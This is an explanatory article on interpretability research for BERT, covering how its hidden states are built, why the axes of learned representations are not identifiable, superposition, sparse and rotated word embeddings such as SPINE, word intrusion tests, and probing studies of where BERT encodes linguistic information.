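# Disentangling the Hidden Layers of BERT into Interpretable Features

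## BERT's hidden layers and what it means to disentangle them

BERT (Bidirectional Encoder Representations from Transformers) is a language model that Google released in October 2018 and that researchers still build on in 2026. It takes a text and computes a vector, or list of numbers, for each word or piece of a word. Other programs use these vectors to classify the text, find names in it or answer questions about it. The vectors work well, but people can rarely tell what property of the text a single number stands for. Disentangling BERT means rewriting its vectors so that individual numbers, or small groups of them, stand for properties a person can name.

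### From a sentence to hidden states

BERT splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. The vocabulary in *BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) has 30,000 tokens. Common words have their own token, but BERT splits rarer words into pieces, so "flightless" becomes "flight" and "less". BERT also adds a special classification token, CLS, to the start of every text.

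Each token starts as the sum of three learned vectors: one for the token itself, one for its position, and one that marks whether it belongs to the first or second passage when the input is a pair. This sum is the input embedding, or layer 0. Each later layer computes a new vector for every token from the previous layer's vectors for all the tokens, both before and after it, with learned weights that set how much each one contributes (self-attention). A layer's output vector for a token is that token's hidden state. BERT-base has 12 layers and 768 numbers per hidden state, and BERT-large has 24 layers and 1,024 numbers. A text of ten tokens therefore yields 130 vectors in BERT-base, counting layer 0, or nearly 100,000 numbers.

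"Crane" means a machine in "the crane lifted the beam" and a bird in "the crane waded into the marsh". Older methods such as word2vec and GloVe produce static embeddings, which give the word the same vector in both sentences. BERT's layer-0 vectors for "crane" are also identical here, because it is the second word in both sentences. From layer 1 on, BERT also uses the neighbouring words to compute each vector, so the two vectors differ. These vectors are called contextual embeddings. Each one represents a single occurrence of a word, so a feature of BERT is a property of individual occurrences.

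BERT's weights come from pretraining on two tasks, neither of which rewards the network for giving a single coordinate a meaning. Pretraining needs no labelled text, and Devlin and colleagues used 800 million words of books and 2.5 billion words of English Wikipedia. In the main task, the training program picks 15% of the tokens at random, and BERT has to predict them from the rest. If the program picks "hairy" in "my dog is hairy", it replaces the word with a mask symbol 80% of the time and with a random word such as "apple" 10% of the time, and leaves it unchanged the other 10%. The treatment varies partly because the mask symbol never occurs in later use. It also means that any ordinary-looking token might be one BERT must predict, so the network has to maintain a context-dependent vector for every token. In the second task, BERT predicts whether one passage actually followed another in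 the source.

After pretraining, a developer can fine-tune BERT by adding a small output layer and training the whole network on labelled examples of one task. For text classification, the output layer takes the final hidden state of the CLS token as a summary of the whole text. Devlin and colleagues warn that this vector is not a meaningful sentence representation before fine-tuning, because pretraining shaped it for the next-passage task. A developer can instead freeze BERT and pass its hidden states to a separate model, such as a probe, which is a small classifier that tests for one linguistic label. Fine-tuning changes the hidden states, so a feature found by disentangling the frozen model may not exist in the fine-tuned one.

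*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022) gives a reason why single coordinates are so hard to interpret, which applies to both word embeddings and the running vector that transformer layers pass along. If every such vector is multiplied by an invertible matrix M, and the weights that use the vectors absorb the inverse of M, the coordinates change but the model's outputs stay exactly the same. The paper calls a basis that can be changed in this way non-privileged. The equivalence is not quite exact in BERT, because a normalisation step in each layer treats the coordinates one by one, but nothing in that step ties a coordinate to a linguistic property.

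### Three aims under one name

Disentanglement has no agreed definition. Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti (2023), in *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models*, call the term vague. In work on text, it covers at least three aims.

In the strictest sense, disentangling a representation means that each coordinate encodes one property. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, describe the intuition that a change in one underlying factor of the data should change one coordinate of the representation. In BERT, for example, one coordinate would change when a verb goes from present to past tense and stay the same when anything else changes.

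A sparse dictionary gives up the idea that the features must fit into the original number of coordinates. It approximates a hidden state h as

h ≈ b + Dz,

where b is a fixed offset, the columns of D are directions (often many more than 768), and z holds the feature activations, nearly all of them zero for any given token. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, give the usual training objective as the average of ‖h − b − Dz‖² + λΩ(z): a reconstruction error plus a penalty on activity. The sparse autoencoder is one network that learns such a dictionary. The hope is that each direction stands for one concept.

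Some researchers want only to split the vector into blocks. In *Disentangling Representations of Text by Masking Transformers*, Zhang, van de Meent and Wallace (2021) tried to separate sentiment from genre in film reviews, toxicity from dialect in tweets, and syntax from semantics. The individual coordinates within a block may still be as hard to interpret as before.

A representation can meet one of these standards and miss another. Here are three ways to encode the third-person forms of "to be", with past and plural as +1 and present and singular as −1:

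| Form | Tense, number | Same axes, turned | Four switches |
|---|---|---|---|
| were | 1, 1 | 2, 0 | 1, 0, 0, 0 |
| was | 1, −1 | 0, −2 | 0, 1, 0, 0 |
| are | −1, 1 | 0, 2 | 0, 0, 1, 0 |
| is | −1, −1 | −2, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 1 |

The tense-and-number code has one property per coordinate but is not sparse. The turned code rotates those two axes by 45 degrees and stretches them to get round numbers. Half of its entries are zero, so it is sparser, but it is harder to interpret. Its first coordinate is positive for "were", negative for "is" and zero for the other two verbs, and neither coordinate gives the tense by itself. The four switches make a good dictionary because they are sparse and each has a plain label such as "past plural", but no single switch represents tense. If any of these codes is placed inside a longer vector whose other coordinates hold the verb's meaning and never depend on its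 grammar, it separates grammar from meaning perfectly. This is true even of the turned code, although each of its coordinates mixes tense and number.

So sparsity does not imply interpretability, and here it favours the worse pair of axes. If we sorted the 30,000 tokens at random into 1,000 groups and gave each token a code with a 1 for its group and 999 zeros, the code would be extremely sparse, but the thirty tokens in each group would have nothing in common. Requiring accurate reconstruction rules out a code this bad, because it discards most of the hidden state, but does not rule out every undesirable code. Lamsiyah and colleagues treat recovering the true underlying structure as a separate test and describe two ways to fail it. A concept can split across several features, or a specialised feature can absorb a broader one, so that the broader feature stays at zero on tokens that have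 the property it represents.

### Why the data do not fix the axes

The turned code is an instance of an old problem in statistics. Moran and Aragam (2025), in *Towards Interpretable Deep Generative Models via Causal Representation Learning*, set it out for linear factor analysis. Suppose each observed vector x arises from a shorter vector z of hidden factors:

x = Bz + ε,

where B is a matrix of loadings, which says how strongly each factor affects each observed number, and ε is noise. Suppose also that the factors are independent standard Gaussians. Take any rotation matrix P. Since PPᵀ is the identity,

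x = BPPᵀz + ε = (BP)(Pᵀz) + ε.

The new factors Pᵀz are Gaussian because they are a linear transformation of a Gaussian vector. They have mean zero and covariance PᵀP = I, so they are independent standard Gaussians, like the old factors. The loadings BP with factors Pᵀz give the same distribution of x as B with z, so no amount of data can distinguish them. If the factors of z were tense and number, each factor of Pᵀz would mix the two.

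The probability density shows the same thing. Hyvärinen and colleagues take the noiseless case in which the loadings form a square orthogonal matrix U. Then

p(x) = (2π)^(−n/2) exp(−½‖Uᵀx‖²) = (2π)^(−n/2) exp(−½‖x‖²),

because an orthogonal matrix does not change lengths. U has dropped out of the formula. They also offer a counting argument: means and covariances determine a Gaussian completely, and there are too few covariances. For vectors of 768 numbers there are 295,296 distinct variances and covariances, against 589,824 unknown entries in a square loading matrix.

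*σ-PCA* (2023) says "A Gaussian is like a circle" and contrasts this with an ellipse, whose long and short axes stand out. Principal component analysis uses differences in variance to find axes, so it will return definite axes for BERT's hidden states, whose variances are unequal. But those axes match the hidden factors only if the true directions are also perpendicular.

The argument depends on the Gaussian assumption, but many linguistic properties, such as whether a verb is in the past tense, look nothing like Gaussians. Independent component analysis (ICA) exploits this. If the factors are independent and at most one of them is Gaussian, the mixing matrix in a linear model is unique up to the order and scale of the factors. *Foundations of Independent Component Analysis* (2026) presents Gaussian sources as the one important exception to that classical result. ICA works, roughly, because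 a sum of independent variables is closer to Gaussian than its parts, so the least Gaussian directions are the unmixed ones. If the four forms of "to be" are equally common, ICA picks the tense-and-number axes, whereas a preference for zeros picks the turned pair.

ICA's way out closes once the mixing may be nonlinear. Locatello and colleagues proved that for any two or more independent factors with a joint density there are infinitely many one-to-one transformations f for which f(z) has exactly the same distribution as z, although every coordinate of f(z) depends on every coordinate of z. Their construction reuses the rotation:

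1. Pass each factor through its own cumulative distribution function, which makes it uniform between 0 and 1.
2. Convert each uniform variable into a standard Gaussian.
3. Rotate with an orthogonal matrix that has no zero entries.
4. Undo the second step and then the first.

The transformation f thoroughly mixes the factors but preserves their original distribution, whether or not it was Gaussian. Two models of the data, one with factors z and one with factors f(z), can therefore generate identical observations, even though a representation that is disentangled for one is entangled for the other. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) adds that even infinite data would not help distinguish them.

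The theorem concerns arbitrary data, and the paper does not claim that disentanglement is hopeless in practice. Real data may have structure that a suitable method can use. Success therefore requires a method whose built-in assumptions fit the data. The theorem also covers only factors with a probability density, which excludes yes-or-no properties such as tense. The paper's experiments give a more practical reason for caution. Across more than 12,000 models trained on seven image data sets, the choice of training objective explained on average 37% of the variance in disentanglement scores. Adding the strength of the regularisation raised this to 59%, and the random seed accounted for the rest. Scores that need no labels, such as reconstruction error, did not reliably identify the good runs. These were small image models with ten latent dimensions, so the percentages cannot be assumed to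 hold for BERT.

Several added assumptions can break the tie:

- Sparsity can apply to the loadings. Moran and Aragam describe a condition under which each factor has at least two "anchor" variables that depend on it alone; a rotation would destroy that pattern of zeros. *On the Identifiability of Nonlinear ICA* (2022) uses a related condition on the structure of the mixing to remove the rotation problem even for Gaussian factors. Sparse coding instead makes the activations sparse, which is a strongly non-Gaussian assumption and brings it close to ICA.
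- Non-negativity works when some data points lie on or near the axes, because turning the axes would then push those points below zero. If every point sits well inside the positive region, a small rotation does no harm and the tie remains. BERT's hidden states contain negative numbers, so here the constraint has to fall on the feature activations.
- Labels are the most direct remedy. Someone who wants a tense coordinate can supply sentences marked for tense. Hyvärinen and colleagues show that observed side information, such as a known grouping of the data or its order in time, can make even nonlinear models identifiable. The price of labels is that they yield only the properties somebody thought to annotate.

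Even if a method returns the same axes on every run, a person may be unable to say what each axis represents.

### Superposition

So far there have been no more factors than coordinates, but under the superposition hypothesis, a network represents more features than it has dimensions. A space of n dimensions can have only n mutually perpendicular directions, but Elhage and colleagues point out that the number of almost perpendicular ones can grow exponentially with n. If features lie along such directions, each active feature produces small false readings of many others, which Elhage and colleagues call interference. Interference does little harm when features are sparse, because overlapping features are rarely active together and a nonlinear step can filter out the small readings.

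They demonstrated the effect in tiny networks trained on artificial data, with five features of unequal importance and only two dimensions to store them. When the features were active most of the time, the network stored the two most important ones in perpendicular directions and dropped the other three. When features were absent 80% of the time, it stored four of them as two pairs of opposites. At 90%, it stored all five as the corners of a pentagon. Features stored this way interfere with one another. In a regular pentagon, an active feature of strength 1 also registers as 0.31 on each of its two neighbours and as −0.81 on the other two. The network's output step sets negative values to zero, and a suitable offset can remove the 0.31 as well.

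*Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) uses the same kind of model with equally important features and defines the regimes by comparing the number of features with the number of dimensions. If there are no more features than dimensions, the feature directions can be perpendicular. Beyond that they must overlap, at first with some features left out and eventually with all of them represented. Whether a trained language model is in the overlapping regime is an empirical question, because the toy networks are built with conditions that favour overlap. The review *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) lists among the assumptions that concepts far outnumber neurons and differ in importance. Elhage and colleagues themselves call it "very unclear" what carries over to real networks.

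Which of the three aims is feasible for BERT depends on whether the hypothesis holds. If BERT-base represents no more than 768 features along perpendicular directions, some rotation of the hidden state would give each feature its own coordinate, and the difficulty is finding that rotation. If it represents several thousand features, no rotation can give each one its own coordinate, and only a larger dictionary can list them all. Unreadable coordinates are expected in both cases, so they can't be used to tell which one is true.

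## How static word embeddings were turned into interpretable features

Before BERT came out, researchers had tried both rotating the axes and using a larger dictionary on static word embeddings. These are an easier case because each word has exactly one vector, so one can sort the vocabulary by a single coordinate and read the top words. In ordinary word vectors, those words usually have little in common. *SPINE* (Subramanian, Pruthi and colleagues, 2017) examined the GloVe coordinates on which "internet" has its largest values. The top words for one of them were "thousands", "residents", "palestinian" and "police".

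### From co-occurrence counts to sparse codes

Murphy, Talukdar and Mitchell proposed non-negative sparse embedding in 2012. They started from a table of co-occurrence statistics, with a row for each word and a column for each context, and approximated it as the product of two matrices. One matrix holds the new word vectors, whose entries must be non-negative and mostly zero, and the other is the dictionary.

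The constraints imitate how people describe things. When psychologists ask volunteers to list the properties of a concept, the volunteers name a few that it has and almost none that it lacks. Subramanian and colleagues suggest that someone describing Pittsburgh might mention its erratic weather and large bridges, but not that it lacks the Statue of Liberty. Guillot, Prouteau and Dugué (2023), in *Sparser is better*, point out that Murphy and colleagues also required good performance. Without that requirement, the raw table of counts would be enough, since each of its columns already has a plain meaning.

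Faruqui, Tsvetkov and colleagues (2015), in *Sparse Overcomplete Word Vector Representations*, applied sparse coding to finished vectors such as word2vec and GloVe, so they did not need the original text. For dense vectors xᵢ, they sought a dictionary D and longer vectors aᵢ that minimise

Σᵢ (‖xᵢ − Daᵢ‖² + λ‖aᵢ‖₁) + τ‖D‖².

The term ‖aᵢ‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the activations. It produces exact zeros because an activation stays at zero unless moving it would reduce the reconstruction error at a rate greater than λ. The last term penalizes the size of the directions in D. Without it, doubling every direction and halving every activation would halve the sparsity penalty and leave the reconstruction unchanged, so repeated rescaling could shrink the penalty toward zero without making the activations any sparser.

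Faruqui and colleagues expanded word vectors from 300 dimensions to 3,000, and from about 50 dimensions to 500 or 960. More than 90% of the entries in the new vectors were zero, but a typical GloVe word still had about 270 active features, far more than a person would use to describe it.

On seven tasks, including sentiment analysis and question classification, the average score rose from 71.0 to 75.2. Some of this gain probably came from the vectors' greater length, because the classifiers were linear and a linear classifier can draw more distinctions with 960 inputs than with 48. The gain was indeed 6.7 points for the 48-number vectors but only 1.4 for word2vec. Two simpler transformations that kept the original length and rounded the entries to a few values lowered the average to 69.0 and 69.8. Faruqui and colleagues also tried making the long vectors non-negative and replacing every non-zero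 activation with 1. The average was 0.6 points higher than with graded activations, so on these tasks it mattered mainly which features were active.

### The word intrusion test

To test whether the new coordinates were easier to interpret, Faruqui and colleagues used the word intrusion test, which Chang and colleagues had introduced in 2009 for topic models. A judge sees five words in random order and tries to pick out the intruder. The other four are the top words of one coordinate. The intruder ranks in the bottom half of that coordinate but in the top 10% of another, which rules out words with low values everywhere. In one item, "naval, industrial, technological, marine, identity", the intruder is "identity". A judge who guesses at random will be right 20% of the time.

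Three judges found the intruder in 57% of the items from the dense vectors and 71% of those from the sparse ones. The improvement is real but modest, and the sample was favourable because Faruqui and colleagues tested only the 25 coordinates with the highest variance in each set of vectors.

### Rotating the axes

Park, Bak and Oh (2017), in *Rotated Word Vector Representations and their Interpretability*, kept all 300 dimensions and looked for better axes. They borrowed their method from psychology, where researchers rotate the factors behind a questionnaire until each question depends mainly on one of them. If A is the matrix of word vectors and T the rotation, the new vectors are the rows of Λ = AT, and the method chooses T to minimise

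f(Λ) = (1 − κ)R + κC.

R is the sum of λᵢⱼ²λᵢₘ² over every word i and every pair of different coordinates j and m, so it is zero only if no word has more than one non-zero entry. C is the sum of λᵢⱼ²λₘⱼ² over every coordinate j and every pair of different words i and m, and it is small when few words have large values on each coordinate. κ, a number between 0 and 1, sets the balance between R and C.

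A pattern of numbers can score well on the criterion by being simple, even if it isn't meaningful. For the four forms of "to be", the tense-and-number axes give R = 8 and C = 24, counting each pair in both orders. The same axes rotated by 45 degrees, without the stretching, give R = 0 and C = 16. The method would therefore choose the rotated axes for every value of κ, even though each one mixes tense with number.

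The results looked better on real vocabulary. Park and colleagues trained word2vec and GloVe vectors for 306,491 words on English Wikipedia. After rotation, the top words on one word2vec coordinate were "twitter", "facebook", "youtube", "myspace" and "internet", and those on another were American place names. A strict rotation preserves the vectors' lengths and the angles between them, so it cannot change scores that depend only on those angles. The correlation with human similarity ratings was 0.374 before and after rotation.

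Testing 16 sets of 300 coordinates with human judges would have taken too long, so Park and colleagues used an automatic measure instead. They divided the average distance between the intruder and a coordinate's top five words by the average distance among those five. The best rotation raised this ratio from 1.258 to 1.596 for word2vec and from 1.095 to 1.289 for GloVe. The sparse vectors of Faruqui and colleagues scored 1.089 and 1.050, lower than the original dense vectors.

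That ranking contradicts the human judges, who did better on the sparse vectors. *Interpretable Neural Embedding with Sparse Words Self-Representation* (Xia and Zhu, 2023) also did not find the same ranking when it computed a similar ratio with Euclidean instead of cosine distance: 1.12 for sparse codes of GloVe and 0.99 for GloVe itself. The ratio seems to depend heavily on such details, so it is weak evidence that rotation beats sparse coding.

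Rotated coordinates also have a negative end. On one coordinate, the words with the highest values were "depends", "depend" and "rely", and those with the lowest were "on", "upon" and "onto". These lists are related, but in most of the rotations, the clearer one end of a coordinate was, the less clear the other tended to be. A non-negative feature avoids this problem because it has only one end to interpret.

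### How SPINE works

SPINE (SParse Interpretable Neural Embeddings) is a sparse autoencoder for finished word vectors. Subramanian and colleagues took the 300-number GloVe and word2vec vectors of 17,000 frequent words, trained on 15,000 of them and kept the other 2,000 for choosing settings. The network maps each vector x to 1,000 hidden units and back:

z = f(xWₑ + bₑ), x̃ = zWₒ + bₒ.

The hidden vector z is the new embedding, and x̃ is the reconstruction. Sparse coding requires solving an optimisation problem to find each word's activations, whereas the trained network here needs only a single matrix multiplication and the function f.

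The function f is a capped rectified linear unit (capped ReLU). It replaces negative numbers with 0 and numbers above 1 with 1, and leaves the rest unchanged. Activations therefore range from 0 to 1, so 0.9 means "almost fully on" for every unit.

Training minimises L = RL + λ₁ASL + λ₂PSL, with both weights set to 1:

- Reconstruction loss (RL) is the average of ‖x − x̃‖² over the words. During training, Subramanian and colleagues added random noise to the input, which made the embeddings 6% sparser at a similar reconstruction loss.
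- Average sparsity loss (ASL) limits how active each unit may be across the vocabulary. If ρₕ is the mean activation of unit h and ρ* the limit, the unit adds max(0, ρₕ − ρ*)² to the loss. A unit below the limit costs nothing.
- Partial sparsity loss (PSL) adds up z(1 − z) over all units for each word and takes the average over words. The product is zero when z is 0 or 1 and largest, at 0.25, when z is 0.5.

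ASL by itself does not make a unit sparse. Subramanian and colleagues illustrate this with a unit whose mean activation over four words should be 0.5. It can meet the target by being half on for all four, in which case it distinguishes none of them:

| Activations on four words | Mean | ASL (limit 0.5) | PSL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0 |

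ASL gives the flat pattern and the selective one the same penalty, while PSL gives the flat pattern the highest possible penalty. PSL can't replace ASL because it gives no penalty to a unit that is fully on for every word, as the last row shows. With the PSL term, the embeddings were 22% sparser for GloVe and 67% sparser for word2vec at comparable reconstruction loss.

Subramanian and colleagues also tried replacing the two sparsity terms with sparse coding's penalty on absolute values. At a given reconstruction loss, this produced less coherent features on an automatic measure. One reason they suggest is that this penalty depends only on the total activation. If one unit is fully on for all four words and a second is always off, the total is 4, the same as if each unit were fully on for two words. ASL penalizes the even split less because every unit has its own limit.

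SPINE uses a limit of ρ* = 0.15, so a unit can be fully on for 2,250 of the 15,000 words without penalty, and a word can have about 150 of the 1,000 units on. Xia and Zhu report 85% sparsity for SPINE, which matches this limit.

### How interpretable SPINE's features are

For the word intrusion test, Subramanian and colleagues used 300 coordinates from each of six sets of vectors. They used every coordinate of the original GloVe and word2vec vectors, which have 300 each, and drew 300 at random from the 1,000 in each sparse set. Three paid online workers answered each item, and the researchers used the majority answer. If all three disagreed, they picked one answer at random.

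Workers found 22.97% of the intruders with the original GloVe vectors and 68.35% with the SPINE version. For word2vec, the share rose from 26.08% to 74.83%. The original vectors were barely better than guessing. The sparse coding method of Faruqui and colleagues reached 28.18% for GloVe and 41.75% for word2vec. All three workers gave the same answer on 22% of the items for the original GloVe vectors and on 47% for the SPINE version.

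These differences are large and more convincing than the earlier result because they do not depend on selecting high-variance coordinates. The comparison with sparse coding somewhat favours SPINE, however. Subramanian and colleagues chose SPINE's settings to maximise an automatic measure of coherence, within a limit on reconstruction loss, whereas Faruqui and colleagues tuned theirs on word similarity. The sparse codes also had 1,000 coordinates, to match SPINE, instead of the 3,000 that Faruqui and colleagues preferred. Neither difference affects the gap between SPINE and the original vectors.

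The percentages overstate the share of interpretable features, because some correct answers are lucky guesses. If we assume that workers always find the intruder in a coherent feature and guess otherwise, about 60% of the GloVe features and 69% of the word2vec features are coherent. The test also covers only a feature's four strongest words, although the feature may be active on more than two thousand. A feature whose top four words are chemistry terms could also be active, less strongly, on quite different words.

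SPINE can also separate the senses of a word. In the word2vec version, the strongest units for "remote" include one that has top words such as "villages", "hamlet" and "huts", and another with "button", "click" and "keyboard". A static embedding has to combine remote places and remote controls in one vector, while the sparse code represents them with separate units. The code does not show which sense a particular sentence uses, because both units are active whenever the word occurs.

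### What the features cost

Subramanian and colleagues compared the embeddings on six classification tasks, for which they give accuracy, and on word similarity, measured as a rank correlation with human ratings (× 100):

| Task | GloVe | SPINE from GloVe | word2vec | SPINE from word2vec |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 71.37 | 72.44 | 73.50 | 72.71 |
| Question type | 82.80 | 88.20 | 88.40 | 92.40 |
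| Sports news | 95.47 | 96.23 | 92.83 | 93.96 |
| Religion news | 79.35 | 83.40 | 83.12 | 82.56 |
| Computer news | 71.68 | 77.47 | 72.71 | 74.38 |
| Noun phrase structure | 73.11 | 74.85 | 78.13 | 75.41 |
| Word similarity | 66.82 | 64.77 | 68.42 | 62.79 |

According to the paper's abstract, SPINE outperforms the popular embeddings on a diverse set of tasks. This holds for GloVe, where six of the seven scores rose, but for word2vec four of the seven fell. SPINE vectors made from word2vec beat the sparse coding baseline on only two tasks.

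Some of the smaller differences are not reliable. When Xia and Zhu repeated five of the classification tasks, both results on religion news reversed, with SPINE now slightly worse than GloVe and better than word2vec. That test set has only 717 documents, so a difference of a few points may be chance. The gain on question type appeared again for both kinds of vector.

Guillot and colleagues also replicated the loss on word similarity. They trained SPINE ten times on each of two English corpora, with several thousand units instead of 1,000, and compared it with word2vec on three sets of human ratings. SPINE's correlation with the ratings was lower than word2vec's in five of the six comparisons, for instance 0.65 compared with 0.72. The loss is plausible because dense vectors encode similarity in fine gradations, which tend to disappear when activations are pushed towards 0 or 1.

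Subramanian and colleagues report, without giving figures, that using 2,000 or more units made the features more interpretable but performance on other tasks much worse, while using 500 made the features less coherent. At the extreme, with one unit per word, every feature has a perfect label but no two words share a feature, so training a classifier on "excellent" doesn't help it with "superb".

Sparse features can differ between training runs. Xia and Zhu trained SPINE twice and found only 7% overlap between the top five dimensions. They were promoting a rival method and do not explain how they matched units across runs, so the exact figure deserves little weight. Guillot and colleagues found that similarity scores hardly varied, with standard deviations of 0.01 or less over ten runs. The two findings are compatible because different sets of features can preserve much the same information.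 A stable score does not show that retraining the network will produce the same features.

A word's description can also be hard to interpret when its individual features are clear, because too many of them are active. In SPINE, about 150 units may be active for one word. Guillot and colleagues propose a goal of roughly ten, citing psychological experiments in which people list or retain about that many features. When they kept only the 50 strongest activations of each word, similarity scores stayed close to their previous level. When they kept ten, the scores fell but remained well above zero.

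### From words to sentences

Trifonov, Ganea and colleagues (2018) extended the idea to whole sentences in *Learning and Evaluating Sparse Interpretable Sentence Embeddings*. They trained a recurrent network, which processes a sentence one word at a time, to compress each sentence into 500 numbers and reconstruct it from them. Their data were over 500,000 sentences of film dialogue and over 600,000 image captions.

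They made the sentence vectors sparse in three ways. The first used an algorithm called k-SVD to fit a dictionary of 2,000 directions to the finished vectors, then represented each sentence with at most k of those directions. The other two made the vectors sparse during training. The k-Sparse model keeps only the k largest numbers in each vector, and Sparsemax converts the vector into proportions that add up to 1, many of them exactly zero.

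Trifonov and colleagues interpreted a feature from the ten sentences in their data that activated it most, since it is impossible to list every sentence. Some features were easy to interpret, such as one whose ten sentences were all captions about a person surfing. Another feature's captions were about goats, kites, lounge chairs and a banana tree, and the researchers could not tell what it represented.

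Instead of asking judges, they scored each feature by the average similarity of its top ten sentences. Their most refined measure is the negative of the distance that the word vectors of one sentence must move to match those of another, so values closer to zero are better. The improvements were small:

| Vectors | Captions | Film dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| Random pairs of sentences | −3.12 | −2.06 |
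| Dense | −3.00 | −1.85 |
| k-SVD, k = 15 | −2.86 | −1.88 |
| k-Sparse, k = 15 | −2.86 | −1.76 |

Fitting a dictionary afterwards helped on the captions, which have a narrow range of subjects and a simple structure, but not on the more varied dialogue. Sparsemax scored worse than the dense vectors on both.

The measure also misses grammatical features. One k-Sparse feature followed a clear pattern, activating on captions that begin "there is a". It still scored −3.47, worse than random pairs, because the researchers had removed common function words before computing similarity.

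Sparsity reduced performance more here than it had with single words. The k-SVD vectors with k = 15 lowered accuracy on question type from 77.6% to 70.2%, and the correlation with human ratings of how related two sentences are fell from 0.61 to 0.33. The k-Sparse model's scores fell less, to 76.8% and 0.55, and it did slightly better than the dense model on three sentiment tasks. Its reconstructions often kept the topic but changed the details. For example, it turned an open box containing four cucumbers into an open box that "makes delicious doughnuts".

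### What the methods relied on

Subramanian and colleagues planned to study the hidden layers of more sophisticated networks next, and Park and colleagues had similar plans for rotation. Several conditions that made word vectors convenient do not hold in a network such as BERT.

SPINE was trained on 15,000 word embeddings, one per word, so a word's features were the same in every sentence. A BERT feature, by contrast, may be active on "crane" in one sentence and not in another.

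Because the vocabulary was small and closed, researchers could also rank every word on every feature. There is no complete list of BERT's hidden states, so researchers have to choose a sample of text, and both the dictionary and the top examples of each feature depend on that choice. For example, a feature for legal language might never appear in a sample of film reviews.

These methods treated a feature as interpretable if its top words made sense as a list. That works for features such as chemistry or place names, but it can miss features that represent a word's grammatical role. For example, if a BERT feature is active on the subject of a sentence, its strongest tokens might be "dog", "treaty", "she" and "Paris". Judges who saw only those words could not identify an intruder, so the feature would fail the word intrusion test even though it has an exact meaning. To recognize that meaning,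 they would need to see the words in their sentences.

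## What probing found about where BERT stores linguistic information

Anyone who wants to rewrite BERT's hidden states as features must first choose a layer or a mixture of layers. From 2019 on, researchers used probes to find which linguistic properties can be read from each layer. Their best-known finding is that grammar becomes readable at earlier layers than meaning. This is true of BERT on average, although some experiments show only a small gap. For newer models, the evidence covers only parts of this sequence from grammar to meaning.

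### How a probe works

To test whether layer 5 encodes verb tense, a researcher could run sentences with labelled verbs through frozen BERT, save each verb's layer-5 hidden state, and train a small classifier to predict the tense from those 768 numbers. She would then measure the classifier's accuracy on new sentences. Repeating this for every layer shows how accurately tense can be predicted from each one.

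Many probes are linear. Li and Subramani (2025), in *Model Internal Sleuthing*, compute theirs in a single step:

W = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹XᵀY.

Each row of X is one hidden state, the matching row of Y has a 1 for the correct label and zeros for the others, and λ sets the penalty on large weights. To label a new hidden state, the probe multiplies it by W and picks the label with the highest score. Each column of W is a direction in BERT's vector space, so a successful linear probe provides a candidate feature for a labelled property.

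However, a probe might also reach high accuracy by memorising which words are past tense, such as "walked". Researchers therefore compare its accuracy with that of a probe trained on layer 0, which has no information about neighbouring words, or on an untrained BERT with random weights. Li and Subramani also give every word form a random label, train an identical probe on those labels, and subtract its accuracy from the original probe's. They call this difference selectivity. If the probe is right 95% of the time about tense and 45% of the time about the random labels, its selectivity is 0.5.

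Even then, as the explanatory post *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes* notes, the result shows only that this kind of probe can extract the property. It does not show that BERT uses the property.

### Edge probing and the pipeline order

Language software used to work as a pipeline. One program tagged parts of speech, another parsed the grammar, and later ones found names, worked out who did what to whom, and matched pronouns to nouns. Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019) asked in *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline* whether these kinds of information become readable in the same order across BERT's layers.

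They used edge probing, which puts different kinds of linguistic annotation into one format. The probe receives the vectors for one or two spans of text and has to predict a label. It sees nothing of the rest of the sentence, so any information about the surroundings must already be in BERT's vectors. The eight tasks can be illustrated with the sentence "Maria blamed the storm for the flood in Paris, but she stayed":

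| Task | Span or spans | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | blamed | past-tense verb |
| Constituents | the flood in Paris | noun phrase |
| Dependencies | blamed; storm | object |
| Entities | Paris | place |
| Semantic roles | blamed; Maria | the one who acts |
| Coreference | Maria; she | same person |
| Semantic proto-roles | blamed; Maria | acted knowingly |
| Relation classification | storm; flood | cause and effect |

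Tenney and colleagues froze BERT, so that training could not rearrange its hidden states to suit a task. Instead of testing each layer alone, they gave the probe a weighted sum of all layers. For token i, the mixed vector is

hᵢ = γ Σₗ sₗhᵢ⁽ˡ⁾,

where l runs from layer 0 to the top layer L, and γ is an overall scale. The mixing weights sₗ are positive and add up to 1. The probe learns them together with its other parameters, separately for each task, so a large weight suggests that the layer is useful for that task. The centre of gravity, Σₗ l·sₗ, summarises the weights as an average depth.

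Their other measure, cumulative scoring, shows how many layers the probe needs. They trained one probe on layer 0 alone, another on layers 0 and 1, and so on up to all layers. If Δₗ is the gain in score from adding layer l, the expected layer is

Σₗ l·Δₗ / Σₗ Δₗ,

with both sums starting at layer 1. This is roughly the average depth at which an example becomes solvable, leaving out those that the probe gets right from layer 0 and those that it never gets right.

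Here are invented results for a model with four layers above the input embedding:

| Layer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixing weight | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| Score using layers up to this one | 60 | 80 | 88 | 90 | 90 |
| Gain from this layer | – | 20 | 8 | 2 | 0 |

The centre of gravity is 0 × 0.10 + 1 × 0.15 + 2 × 0.40 + 3 × 0.25 + 4 × 0.10 = 2.1. The expected layer is (1 × 20 + 2 × 8 + 3 × 2 + 4 × 0) / 30 = 1.4. Five equal mixing weights would give a centre of gravity of 2.0, so a value near the middle can mean either that the middle layers matter most or that all layers matter equally. To tell these cases apart, Tenney and colleagues also measured how far each set of weights was from uniform.

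In BERT-large, both measures gave the same broad order, with part of speech first, followed by constituents, dependencies, semantic roles and coreference. BERT-base showed much the same order, and each task's most useful layers were at about the same relative depth as in BERT-large.

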